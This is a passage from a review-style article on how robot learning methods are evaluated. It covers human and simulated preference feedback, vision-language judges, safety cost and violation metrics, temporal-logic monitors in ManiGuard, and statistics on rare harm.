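The comments from the RoboArena evaluators are more convincing. Without being asked to look for these faults, they noticed a robot wandering towards plastic food and another that kept grabbing a cup after finishing its task. Rules against both would be easy to write after seeing the videos, but probably no one would have thought of them beforehand.

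People who watch a robot's new behaviour during training can also object to problems that no one anticipated when writing a list of rules. Hussonnois and colleagues give this as a reason for collecting feedback while skills are still forming. However, people can object only to behaviour in the segments they see, and with 40 or even 1,280 questions they will never see most of it.

### What a preference can miss

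A reward model adds up the scores of the steps in a segment, so many pleasant steps can outweigh one terrible one. Suppose a robot serves a drink gracefully for 24 steps, which score 1 each, but jabs the person in the eye in the 25th, which scores −10, for a total of 14. A dull but harmless delivery that scores 0.5 at every step totals 12.5, and the model predicts that 82% of people would prefer the delivery with the jab. Training on comparisons that include jabs would make the penalty much larger, but if jabs are rare, the labellers may never see one.

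Averaging over people can have a similar effect. If nine experts give a recording an 8 and the tenth, who noticed the gripper scrape someone's sleeve, gives it a 2, the average is 7.4, still near the top of the acceptable range. The average almost hides the most important grade. Reporting the lowest grade next to the average would keep it visible.

Short segments are another weakness, because they can separate a mistake from its consequences. HaSD's segments were a third of a run in the circular room, a quarter in the room with hazards and an eighth in the room with the box. A robot that nudges a vase to the edge of a shelf in one segment may look competent, and the vase may not fall until a later one. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, describes how an early mistake can stay dormant until the robot next touches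 an object, and how unsafe behaviour can persist even though the task succeeds. Longer segments would help, but they would take more time to watch and make it harder to tell which part the person disliked.

A camera can't record how hard a gripper squeezes a wrist or whether a motor is overheating, and it may miss a person standing just outside the frame. The collision criterion in Eval-Actions covers only contacts that experts can identify from the video or, where available, the robot's logs, so Liu and colleagues call the criterion evidence of quality and not a complete safety certification.

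Evaluators who stand next to the robot can notice more, but the score may not reflect what they notice. In a second part of RoboColosseum, each policy trained on 100 demonstrations of a task and then had 25 attempts at it. Evaluators could stop any attempt that risked damage, and a stopped attempt counted as a failure with no progress. They halted one policy, LingBot-VLA v2, after a single attempt at a drawer task with a two-armed robot, so it received 0% for both progress and success. The same policy also received 0% for both on a task that involved putting a marker in a holder with a different arm, but there it completed all 25 attempts without a safety stop. Only a footnote in the results identifies which zero came from a safety stop.

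## Whose judgements the metrics contain

The human evaluators who stopped the drawer robot in RoboColosseum were standing next to it. But in skill discovery, what researchers call human feedback usually comes from a written reward function.

Even research on disagreement between people often simulates the people. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies robots that learn from a crowd with different goals, but each member of the crowd is a reward function. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups users by taste, and those users are scripts. The table shows who gave the feedback in several studies.

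| Method | Main robot experiments | Feedback from people on the same kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| QDHF (similarity judgements) | Program that reads true positions | None |
| HaSD (comparisons) | Written reward function | 1,400 answers from the researchers |
| Category labels | Written reward functions | 400 labels from the researchers |
| COLLIE (good, neutral or bad) | Program that applies task rules | 40 labels per run in one task |
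| Lin and Brown (crowd comparisons) | Written reward functions | None |

The papers say so in their methods sections, but someone who reads only the abstracts can easily miss it. HaSD's abstract, for example, mentions human feedback and human values but not simulation.

### The simulated annotator

Early work on preferences often used a perfect annotator, a program that always chose the segment with the higher total reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and built a benchmark with flawed annotators. Their program first adds up the rewards in each segment:

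R = Σ γ^(H−t) × r(t)

Here r(t) is the written reward at step t, and H is the number of steps. If γ is 1, all steps count equally. If γ is 0.9, the first step of a 25-step segment counts only 8% as much as the last, which imitates a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. The program then chooses between two segments with the Bradley-Terry formula, after multiplying the difference between their totals by an extra number, β, for how consistently the annotator follows the reward. A β of zero gives a coin toss, and a very large β gives the perfect annotator. The benchmark changes one setting at a time:

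| Annotator | Setting | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β very large | The higher total always wins |
| Inconsistent | β = 1 | The lower total sometimes wins, mostly when the two are close |
| Mistaken | 10% error rate | One answer in ten is reversed |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Later steps count more |
| Skipping | Minimum total | No answer if both segments score too low |
| Undecided | Minimum difference | A tie if the totals are close |

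Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, but wrong answers often made them perform much worse. On the four-legged robot, an annotator that skipped pairs or declared ties was more useful than one that answered every question perfectly.

All these errors are departures from the same written reward. Suppose that reward checks only whether the glass arrives, and the earlier robot that carries a glass of water on its back delivers it at the same moment as another robot delivers one by hand. The two totals are equal, so the simulated annotator prefers each delivery half the time. Making the annotator short-sighted or careless doesn't change those odds. No setting can make it penalise the posture, because posture isn't in the reward.

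Random mistakes also matter less as answers accumulate. An annotator that reverses one answer in ten still picks the better segment 90% of the time, so more answers make the ranking clearer. But a robot cannot learn about posture from an annotator that never considers it, no matter how many answers the annotator gives.

### The circular test

The usual experiment with a simulated annotator has three steps:

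1. A written reward generates all the answers.
2. The method fits a reward model to the answers and trains skills that score well on it.
3. The researchers grade the finished skills with the original written reward.

A high grade shows that the method recovered the written rule from the answers. Concluding that people would like the skills also requires assuming that the rule ranks behaviours as people would, which the experiment does not test.

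HaSD shows how much can depend on that assumption. For the circular room, Hussonnois and colleagues state the preference that paths should go as far as possible from the start while avoiding unsafe regions. Their reward adds the distance from the start and the distance just moved, and subtracts 1 for each step in a hazard. Over a 25-step segment, a path that stays 0.05 units further out gains 1.25, which outweighs the penalty for one step in a hazard. For the square room they wrote nearly the same sentence but set the penalty at 100. Someone who read only the sentences couldn't tell that a hazard counted a hundred times as much in the square room. The alignment scores can't show which penalty is closer to what people want, because each room's score uses that room's own reward.

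This circularity is harmless when the question is how well a method learns. To compare learning methods, Lee and colleagues divided each agent's reward by that of an agent trained directly on the written rule. This ratio is a sensible measure of how much performance an agent loses by learning from preferences instead of from the rule. The same kind of score is misleading when a paper presents it as evidence of alignment with human values.

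### How closely written rewards match people

A few studies have compared a written reward with people's actual judgements. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), one person judged 1,000 pairs of simulated flight manoeuvres. Excluding 76 ties, the person and a carefully designed reward agreed on only 60.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the reward, which they think misses much of what an observer values in acrobatics. That is plausible, since a policy trained on the person's judgements flew a loop on a real aircraft. But some of the disagreement could also come from the single annotator's taste or inconsistency.

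*Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives an example of what rewards miss. Five volunteers compared clips of robot behaviour, and in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward to help with close calls. This probably made the volunteers more likely to choose the clip with the higher reward, so their agreement with the written reward rule would be weak evidence that the rule is right.

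Another approach is to train the same method separately on a program's answers and on people's. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this on seven robot datasets. The average score was 78.6 with the program's answers and 75.5 with people's. Most results barely changed, but on one dataset for a two-legged walker the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. This is good evidence that the method copes with real answers but poor evidence about which walker people would prefer, because the benchmark's written reward graded both. If people had preferred a slower, steadier walk and the method had learned it, the score would also have fallen.

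### Researchers as annotators

The checks on HaSD and the label-based method used real people, but in both cases the people were the researchers.

For HaSD, Hussonnois and colleagues compared 1,400 random pairs of path segments from earlier training runs in an hour. They looked at still images of the paths, which let them answer every 2.6 seconds. They then trained a reward model on these answers and used it in place of the annotator while training a new set of skills. The hypervolume, their combined measure of coverage and alignment, was similar to what they got with the written reward. They attribute the remaining difference to noise, including errors that the reward model passed on.

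In this arrangement, no person watched the new skills develop or could object to unexpected behaviour. A model trained on old paths would have assessed such behaviour, and it could only extrapolate from those paths.

The check on category labels was more direct, because people labelled segments while the robot was learning. Even so, 30% of the 400 labels that Hussonnois and colleagues gave for the circular room with four sectors differed from the program's labels.

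They give two reasons. People and the program are both somewhat random, and, more importantly, the written reward was stricter than the people were. The program rejects a path just outside a sector because it earns no reward, while a person often accepts it as close enough.

The 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs of the program would label the same segment differently. The program picks the category with the highest reward, then applies that label with a probability that rises with the reward, and otherwise labels the segment "irrelevant". If that probability is 60% for some segment, two runs will give different labels 48% of the time. Running the program twice on the same segments would show how much of the 30% comes from randomness and how much is real disagreement.

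Still, these people knew the task and were judging dots in a circle, where the right answer is about as clear as it can be. The point at which a stumble becomes a run is much less clear, so people could well disagree more about robots with bodies.

Researchers' labels on simple paths show that the interface works, that a session takes minutes, not days, and that the method tolerates some human inconsistency. They can't show that outsiders would choose the same rule, because the researchers already knew the rule and were trying to apply it. They also reveal nothing about posture, force or noise, because a dot has none of these. The path labels collected for COLLIE have the same limits.

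### The case for simulation

Simulated annotators are still worth using, mainly because human judgements take so long to collect. In the square room with hazards, HaSD used 2,800 comparisons per training run. With five robots and five runs each, that makes 70,000 comparisons, or 50 hours of work at the researchers' own pace. Each change to the method would require another 50 hours, and video clips of walking robots take longer to judge than pictures of paths.

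A team that had to pay for this would probably do fewer runs, and its results would depend more on luck. Other laboratories can also use exactly the same program as their annotator, so a method can't score better because its volunteers were more patient. Researchers can also make a program commit 10% more mistakes while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do with people.

A team could check whether a simulated annotator is trustworthy by measuring how often it agrees with people from outside the project. The team would show these people a few hundred clips in pairs, including some from the finished skills, and ask which clip in each pair they prefer, without telling them the written rule. It would also need to measure how often the outsiders agree with one another. If two outsiders agree on 80% of pairs and the simulated annotator agrees with each of them on 78%, it can replace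 a person almost as well as another person could. If it agrees with them on only 60%, as in the flight experiment, its answers shouldn't count as human preferences.

The disagreements would also be useful. If outsiders consistently accept paths that end just outside a sector, the team can make the reward fall gradually at the sector's edge, which imitates people better than reversing answers at random. A separate group should then judge the final skills, so that they aren't evaluated only by the rule used to train them.

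### When people disagree

When people replace the program, the scores can depend on which people are chosen, because individual raters differ, especially when no robot has obviously failed. In the SPECTRA study, Genua and colleagues measured how closely single raters' scores matched, where 1 is perfect agreement, and found 0.82 for all rollouts but only 0.58 for successful ones. Averaging all fifteen raters raised the reliability of the successful scores to 0.95, so a large panel gives a stable average even when its members disagree, which a study with one or two annotators can't rely on.

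Raters of computer-generated robot video disagree even more often. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two people scoring short clips for physical realism gave the same score in 53.6% of 8,093 judgements. For consistency between camera views, they agreed 56.0% of the time. Exact agreement is a strict standard, since scores one step apart count as a mismatch, but we still shouldn't expect a program to match a single rater much more often than the raters matched each other.

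Lin and Brown start from the hope that people who want different things still agree about what is dangerous. They write each annotator's reward as a sum:

r = r_user + r_share

The first part of each annotator's reward reflects their own goal, such as a preferred speed. The second, which is the same for everyone, is −K in any state on a list of unsafe states and 0 in all others. If K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward per step, where L is the length of the run, no personal reward can outweigh a single unsafe step, so every annotator prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a reward model trained on unlimited answers from these annotators will also rank safe runs above unsafe ones.

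Lin and Brown use a smaller penalty in their experiments. In one task, a ball has to roll at a chosen speed without crossing the lines on either side. Segments last 64 steps and the personal reward is at most 1 per step, so the proof needs a penalty K above 128, but they set K to 10 because larger values hindered exploration. As a result, a simulated annotator who wants a speed of 5 gives about 5 points to a safe segment at a standstill and 14 points to one at full speed with five steps over the line (64 − 5 × 10), so it prefers the unsafe segment. Such pairs may be rare in the data, but even these simulated annotators don't always put safety first.

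The method infers a hidden goal from each batch of 16 comparisons and learns skills suited to each goal. A controller then combines the skills for new tasks whose rewards don't account for safety. Lin and Brown tested two versions on six simulated tasks, with three runs each, against a baseline that trains a reward model on everyone's answers and adds it to the task reward. The table gives safety cost relative to an agent trained on the task reward alone. Task reward is scaled from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for a method given the true safety penalty.

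| Method | Safety cost | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Task reward plus pooled reward model, equal weights | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Skills from the crowd, first version | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Skills from the crowd, second version | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The pooled model does reasonably well here, but its results depend heavily on the weights, and also on who gives the most answers. When ten times as many comparisons came from one goal as from each of the others, the pooled model still ranked safe runs above unsafe ones, but it overrated whatever the majority wanted. The skill-based method was less affected on average.

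Lin and Brown also reversed some of the answers at random. Safety got worse while the task reward hardly changed, so a team tracking only task performance would not have noticed the damage.

None of these experiments includes a majority that overlooks a risk, because every simulated annotator has the same list of unsafe states. Suppose a robot can carry hot coffee straight over a seated person's lap or go around the chair. Ninety out of a hundred annotators prefer the direct route because it is quicker, and ten prefer the detour because they have thought about spills. A model trained on their pooled preferences predicts that the direct route wins 90% of the time and scores it 2.2 points higher. Adding another thousand annotators won't help if nine in ten still don't think of spills.

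The skill-based method might treat the detour as one group's goal and learn a skill for it. But if the reward is based only on speed, the controller will still choose the direct route. The shared part of the reward, which was supposed to contain the safety rule, then contains nothing about coffee.

Lin and Brown discuss a related case in which annotators count the same hazards but tolerate different amounts. The only limit they all share is the most permissive one. If nine accept no spills and the tenth accepts five, the shared rule allows five. Recruiting more annotators can therefore only loosen the rule or leave it unchanged. Lin and Brown acknowledge that larger crowds are more likely to include people with inconsistent safety standards, and that nobody knows whether real annotators share a safety rule in the way the method assumes.

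Kim and colleagues respond to disagreement by training one policy for each group of like-minded users. This suits differences of taste, such as how briskly a powered leg brace should move, because a minority gets its own policy instead of being outvoted. But the disagreement in the coffee example was less about taste than about a danger that ten people noticed and ninety missed. Separate policies would give those ninety a robot that carries coffee over their laps.

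Votes alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a team also needs the voters' reasons. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) asks people to explain each choice between two robot videos in their own words, and found that this also made the choices more accurate. The team could read the minority's explanations and add any hazard they mention to the written safety rules, however few people raised it.

### Models that judge robot video

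Vision-language models are an increasingly common substitute for human evaluators. They can watch thousands of videos and apply criteria written in ordinary language, so they don't need a reward function for each task. Unlike most simulated annotators, several of them have been through a direct comparison with people:

| Judge | Test | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in *OSCAR* (2026) | 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes | Same verdict on 78% |
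| Qwen3-VL with extra training, in *GigaWorld-1* (2026) | Over 5,000 videos scored on three levels | Same score on 87.8%, correlation 0.76 |
| Specially trained judge, in *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) | 50 videos | Same order for 87.6% of pairs |
| Qwen3-VL without extra training, tested by Genua and colleagues | 105 simulated rollouts | Correlation 0.28, or 0.05 among successes |

The two judges with extra training did best, but their tests were more like their training than a new robot would be. The 87.8% agreement also overstates the judge's accuracy if most videos get the same score. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

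A judge that is right 78% of the time can seriously distort success rates. Suppose it misjudges 22% of successes and 22% of failures. A policy that succeeds in 10% of attempts will appear to succeed in about 28%, because the judge passes so many of its failures. One that succeeds in 40% will appear to succeed in about 44%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 17. A team could correct for this by measuring the two error rates separately, provided they stay the same on new videos. *OSCAR* checked its judge on real clips and then used it on generated ones, where the error rates may be different.

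Judging quality is harder than judging success. Genua and colleagues gave their model the same task description and criteria as the human raters. The model gave every successful can placement the same score. For plugging in a charger, it tended to give higher scores to the successful attempts that people liked less (correlation −0.62), but there were only eight such attempts. The researchers point out that small misalignments are difficult to see on video. Stronger models existed by late 2026 and may do better, but they can't recover details the camera didn't record.

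Some teams check their model judges only against other models. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models rate robot videos and kept the two that agreed most with each other. This helps weed out an erratic judge, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make, such as overlooking a gripper scraping someone's sleeve.

The risk is greater when a judge also supplies the training signal, because its blind spots then affect both the behaviour and the grade, as a written reward's do. *RoboAlign-R1* compares its judge with eight others on fifty videos that people had scored, and describes this as a cross-check, not a replacement for human evaluation. Fifty videos are enough to identify a bad judge, but probably too few to include the rare accident that matters most.

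## Safety: costs, violations and inaction

Physical safety is separate from how safe people feel near a robot. Researchers usually score it by having a program count hazardous events, because accidents are rare and easy to miss on video. In their survey of robot manipulation, Kim and colleagues include among these events harm to people, the robot, objects and surroundings, as well as states from which the robot can't recover the task. Researchers have to define each event as a test that a program can run, such as whether a force exceeds 100 newtons or a cup tilts more than 15 degrees.

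The most lenient measure adds up a cost over a run, so a little danger adds little to the total. Safe state coverage is the number of safe places a robot visits minus the number of hazardous ones. A violation rate is the share of runs in which the robot breaks a rule at least once, and the safe-success rate is the share in which it finishes its task without breaking any.

### Accumulated cost

The safety cost of a rollout is the sum of a cost c over its steps. Researchers usually report the average over N rollouts:

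C = (1/N) × Σ over rollouts Σ over steps c(s, a)

In the simplest version, c is 1 in a hazardous state and 0 elsewhere. An average cost of 5 over ten deliveries could mean that the robot spent five steps in a hazard on every delivery, or that it spent 50 steps in a hazard on one delivery and none on the other nine. HaSD's cost of 6.7 in the navigation test could reflect either pattern.

This version also measures how long a violation lasts, not how severe it is. A robot that leans too hard on a table for 20 steps receives a cost of 20, while one that strikes someone's hand for a single step receives a cost of 1. Kim and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy with a low total cost may still make brief hazardous contacts, and they want benchmarks to report maximum force as well. A force limit can also miss brief contacts. One method they describe fails a trial if the force exceeds 30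 newtons for three steps in a row, so a sharp blow that lasts two steps would pass.

A cost added up after the run comes too late to guide the robot. Some methods therefore train a safety critic, a network that predicts how likely an action is to lead to a hazard. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, added one to skill discovery. Their method, SASD, uses an indicator I(s) that is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates

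Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

In an unsafe state, Q is 1. Otherwise it is the expected risk at the next step, multiplied by a number γ slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, a certain collision five steps away gives a Q of 0.59 and one 30 steps away gives 0.04, so the critic mainly warns of hazards that are close. The robot then learns to maximise

skill reward − λ(Q − ε)

Here ε is the risk that the user will tolerate, and the weight λ grows while the predicted risk is above it.

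The researchers trained a simulated two-armed robot to handle a box, using LSD's distance reward to encourage variety. They listed five unsafe states:

- a joint beyond 95% of its physical limit
- a joint turning faster than 10 radians per second
- a contact force of 100 newtons or more on the robot
- a hand moving faster than 2 metres per second
- the box leaving the robot's reach

The safety rate is the share of runs that contain none of these violations. Since a controller would later switch between skills, each training run used three random skills in a row, for 100 steps each. Switching more or less often made almost no difference to the safety rate. The rate fell gradually in runs longer than the 300 steps used in training, but stayed above 90%. That is a good result for a simulation, but a robot with an independent 10% risk of a violation in each run would have only a 35% chance of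 completing ten runs without one.

The researchers then trained controllers to move or turn the box to a target, with a reward that ignored safety. Controllers that used skills from ordinary skill discovery had almost no safe runs on any of the three tasks. Those that used SASD's skills were much safer, learned faster and performed better, perhaps because safe skills leave fewer options to search. This is good evidence that safety built into a skill library carries over to later tasks, at least for the hazards on the list, which doesn't include force on a person or spilled liquid.

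Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, applied a similar constraint to a real four-legged robot that learned from five hours of its own experience. The user defines a cost that is zero or negative in safe states (here, when the robot is upright) and positive in all others. For every skill, the expected discounted sum of these costs must not exceed zero.

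How strict the limit is depends on how the user defines the cost. If upright states cost 0, any chance of a fall breaks the limit. If they cost −0.1 and lying on the floor costs 1, about ten upright steps can offset one on the floor. The robot's skills helped it keep walking after damage, and it beat the alternatives in three of five real-world tests, but those tests measured how well it walked, not how often it fell.

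### Safe state coverage

A robot can keep its safety cost at zero by standing still. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues observe in *Safe But Not Sorry* that methods for safe exploration often produce overly cautious policies that perform worse. Safe state coverage does not reward inaction, because a robot must move to score.

*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which presents DoDont, introduced the measure to test robots on a simulated floor with one hazardous side. If library A reaches 100 safe squares and 30 hazardous ones, it scores 70. If library B reaches 60 safe squares and no hazardous ones, it scores 60. A ranks higher even though only A enters hazardous squares.

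In this score, one extra safe square offsets one hazardous square. If the penalty for each hazardous square were more than 1.33 points, B would win. Someone whose hazards are puddles might accept the usual one-point penalty, but someone whose hazards are stairwells would want a much larger one. The score also doesn't include how often the robot enters a square, so a stairwell that fills one square subtracts one point whether one run ends there or fifty do.

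A score near zero is also ambiguous. A robot can get one by covering 100 safe and 100 hazardous squares or by hardly moving. When Yang and colleagues used the measure, LSD and the agent trained on CLIP scores alone barely moved and came last, despite their low flip rates in the flipping experiment. Reporting the two counts separately, as "100 safe, 30 hazardous", would remove the ambiguity and let readers choose their own penalty for hazardous squares.

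### Rules and monitors

A violation rate is stricter, because a single breach means the whole run counts as unsafe. It requires a rule that a program can check, and some rules concern the order of events, such as requiring a robot to close the lid on a jar of beans before lifting it.

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over time. Their rule for the jar requires that it stay on the table until its lid is closed, and that it never tip over or fall to the floor.

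Before each run, software turns the rule into a monitor. For the first part of the rule, the monitor needs only three states: lid not yet closed, lid closed, and rule broken. At every step it reads from the simulator whether the jar is resting on the table and how far the lid is open. If the jar leaves the table before the lid has closed, the monitor switches to "rule broken" and stays there. The monitor never stops the robot, so a run can break the rule and still complete the task.

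This is a "weak until", so the lid never has to close as long as the jar stays on the table. A "strong until" would require the lid to close eventually, so a robot that did nothing would count as unsafe. The weak version separates failing the task from breaking the rule, but it also lets a robot get a perfect safety record by doing nothing.

The safe-success rate closes this loophole by counting only runs in which the robot completes the task without ever breaking the rule. It is the main measure in ManiGuard.

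### Apparent safety through inaction

ManiGuard has 200 base tasks for a simulated robot arm, in six families:

| Family | Tasks | Rule in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 55 | Don't topple or drop anything, or spill any liquid being carried |
| Cabinet | 35 | Don't topple or drop the objects near the drawer |
| Lid | 30 | Keep the container on the table until it has its lid on, and don't drop it |
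| Stack | 28 | Take the stack apart without toppling or dropping anything |
| Jar | 26 | Keep the jar on the table until it is closed, and don't tip or drop it |
| Dusty | 26 | Don't touch or drop the food |

Each task has a standard version and four variations, which change the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the room. Peng and colleagues ran each policy three times on all 1,000 scenarios. Including additional experiments, the study has more than 23,000 rollouts.

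Peng and colleagues tested three policies as released and four after fine-tuning on 40 demonstrations per task. Every demonstration completed its task without breaking the rule. The table gives percentages for the standard versions. The last column includes only what they call engaged runs, in which the robot touched an object relevant to the task.

| Policy | Completed task | Completed safely | Broke rule | Engaged | Broke rule when engaged |
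|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as released | 1.8 | 0.3 | 22.3 | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| π0, as released | 0.7 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 |
| SmolVLA, as released | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 31.8 | 29.8 | 17.5 | 83.7 | 20.9 |
| π0, fine-tuned | 32.0 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 95.8 | 24.8 |
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 19.7 | 15.5 | 28.0 | 87.0 | 32.2 |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 9.5 | 7.5 | 37.3 | 88.7 | 42.1 |

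The released policies broke the rule in 17% to 22% of runs, which makes them look 78% to 83% safe, but they touched nothing relevant in 44% to 67% of runs and almost never completed a task. When they did touch something relevant, they broke the rule 30% to 54% of the time.

The overall violation rate is the engagement rate multiplied by the violation rate among engaged runs. For π0.5, fine-tuning changed it from

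0.413 × 0.540 = 0.223

to

0.837 × 0.209 = 0.175

In 100 runs, the released policy touches something in about 41 and breaks the rule in 22 of those. The fine-tuned policy touches something in about 84 and breaks the rule in 18. The overall violation rate fell by only about five percentage points, but the number of runs in which the robot touched something without breaking the rule rose from 19 to 66.

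After fine-tuning, π0's overall accident rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%, even though its rate among engaged runs fell. The rate among engaged runs is the better measure of how safely a policy handles objects, and someone who saw only the overall rate would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made π0's handling less safe. The overall rate still matters to people who clean up after the robot, because π0 caused more accidents per 100 runs once it became more active.

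A weakness of the engaged rate is that it depends on which tasks the robot engages with. No policy broke the rule on Clutter in simulation, so the fine-tuned π0.5 had a lower rate partly because Clutter made up 29% of its engaged runs, compared with 12% for the released version. The improvement is still real, because the rate calculated from the outcome counts without Clutter falls from 61% to 29%. For π0, the fall is larger without Clutter, from 51% to 35% rather than from 30% to 25%. The 30% was low mainly because Clutter made up more than two fifths of the engaged runs behind it.

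Task success rates also don't show violations. The fine-tuned policies broke the rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs. The fine-tuned versions of π0 and π0.5 completed almost the same share of tasks, but π0 broke the rule in 24% of runs and π0.5 in 17.5%.

The safe-success rate avoids both problems but doesn't separate harmless failures from harmful ones. On Cabinet, the fine-tuned π0.5 and SmolVLA both scored 0%, but π0.5 broke the rule in 30% of runs and SmolVLA in 59%. Someone choosing between them would also need the violation rate.

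### From simulation to a real arm

Peng and colleagues also tested three of the fine-tuned policies on a real arm, with one Clutter scene and one shortened Cabinet task. They ran each policy 30 times on the standard scene, 15 times with a recoloured target and 15 times with the objects moved. They then ran matching tests in simulation. The table shows how many of each 30 runs broke the rule.

| Scene | Policy | Simulation | Real arm |
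|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, standard | π0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | π0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 0 | 17 |
| | π0 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, standard | π0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| | π0 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 4 | 19 |
| | π0 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 9 | 4 |

Across the twelve rows, violation rates in simulation barely correlated with those on the real arm (0.09), while task success (0.91) and safe success (0.88) correlated strongly. In each scene, the three policies ranked in the same order on safe success in simulation and on the real arm. The simulator is useful for choosing between policies, but not for predicting how often the chosen one will knock something over.

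Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring. The monitor needs data from the simulator, so an operator had to score the real runs and may have counted knocks that the monitor would have allowed. The real scenes also only approximated the simulated ones. Still, the same kinds of accident occurred in simulation and on the real arm. In both, for example, GR00T knocked over an object before opening the drawer.

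### Rare harm

A clean record says little about rare accidents unless it is very long. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the true violation rate were 1%, a team would still see 300 clean runs about one time in twenty. At that rate, a robot making 100 deliveries a day would break the rule about once a day.

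If every run is clean, the upper limit on the true violation rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The 30 clean runs of π0.5 on the standard Clutter scene with the real arm are therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, more than the total number of runs in the ManiGuard study.

A record without violations is even weaker evidence of safety when the robot often fails to act. The released SmolVLA had no violations in 165 runs on the standard Clutter tasks, but it touched a relevant object in only 33 of them. The 165 runs suggest a violation rate below 2%, but the rate in runs where it touches a relevant object could be almost 9%.

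The calculation also assumes that future runs will be like the tested ones. The fine-tuned π0.5 had no violations in 825 simulated Clutter runs, including the variations, which suggests an upper limit of about 0.4% on its violation rate. But it broke the rule in 17 of 30 runs on the real arm with a recoloured target or moved objects. The 825 runs also repeated 55 base tasks many times, so they provide less evidence than 825 independent runs would.

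### Written rules and human oversight

Written rules make it practical to check thousands of runs. A monitor always gives the same verdict on the same recording, and it identifies which part of the rule the robot broke and when. In ManiGuard, the weakest policies usually broke the rule almost as soon as they touched something. On the Stack tasks, the fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 typically got about a quarter of the way through the time left after first contact before breaking it. A single verdict at the end of each run would not show this difference.

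The main drawback is that a monitor can detect only what its rule describes. In ManiGuard, an object counts as dropped only when it comes within about 5 centimetres of the floor, so a plate that falls onto the table passes if it lands upright. A container can lose up to 15% of its liquid before the monitor records a spill. Once the jar's lid has closed, the robot could reopen it in mid-air without breaking the rule. None of the rules limits how hard the robot pushes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that "safe" in their results means only that the robot broke no written rule.

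It is easier to write rules about where a robot goes than about how it moves. In DoDont's test with a hazardous side, a hand-written reward of 1 for safe ground and 0 for hazardous ground gave the best result, and Yang and colleagues found the same in their own tests. A hand-written reward worked less well for teaching the cheetah to run without flipping. Kim and colleagues think normal running sometimes triggered the penalty for flipping, which kept the robot from learning to run properly. A safety score that used the same test for flipping could record violations for a robot that was running well.

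People can notice hazards that nobody has listed. The evaluators who stopped the drawer robot in RoboColosseum didn't need a rule about drawers to see that it might cause damage. But a person can watch only a few robots at once and may react too late. In their survey, Kim and colleagues point out that an unsafe course of action often looks reasonable until there is no time to recover.

An automatic alarm can tell the person when to look, but if accidents are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are heading for an accident, and the alarm sounds in 90% of those runs and 10% of the others. The person gets 9 real alarms and 99 false ones, and may start to ignore them.

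Human oversight can also make a robot look safer than it is. If a supervisor stops 20 of 100 runs just before a collision and the other 80 finish without a violation, the violation rate is zero. The survey describes an intervention rate, the share of time steps in which someone or something has to step in. Reporting both rates shows how much the robot relied on the supervisor.

The 20 stopped runs can also improve the written rules. If the supervisor records the reason for each stop, the team can add a rule for any hazard not yet covered. The team can then use a monitor to check recordings of every earlier run against the new rule without repeating the runs, provided the recordings include the relevant measurements.

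## Comfort and perceived safety around a robot

Perceived safety is how safe people feel near a robot, whatever the actual risk. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) contrasts it with physical safety, which researchers can calculate from quantities such as distance and speed. Perceived safety also depends on mood, trust and past experience, so two people at the same distance from the same robot can feel different levels of safety.

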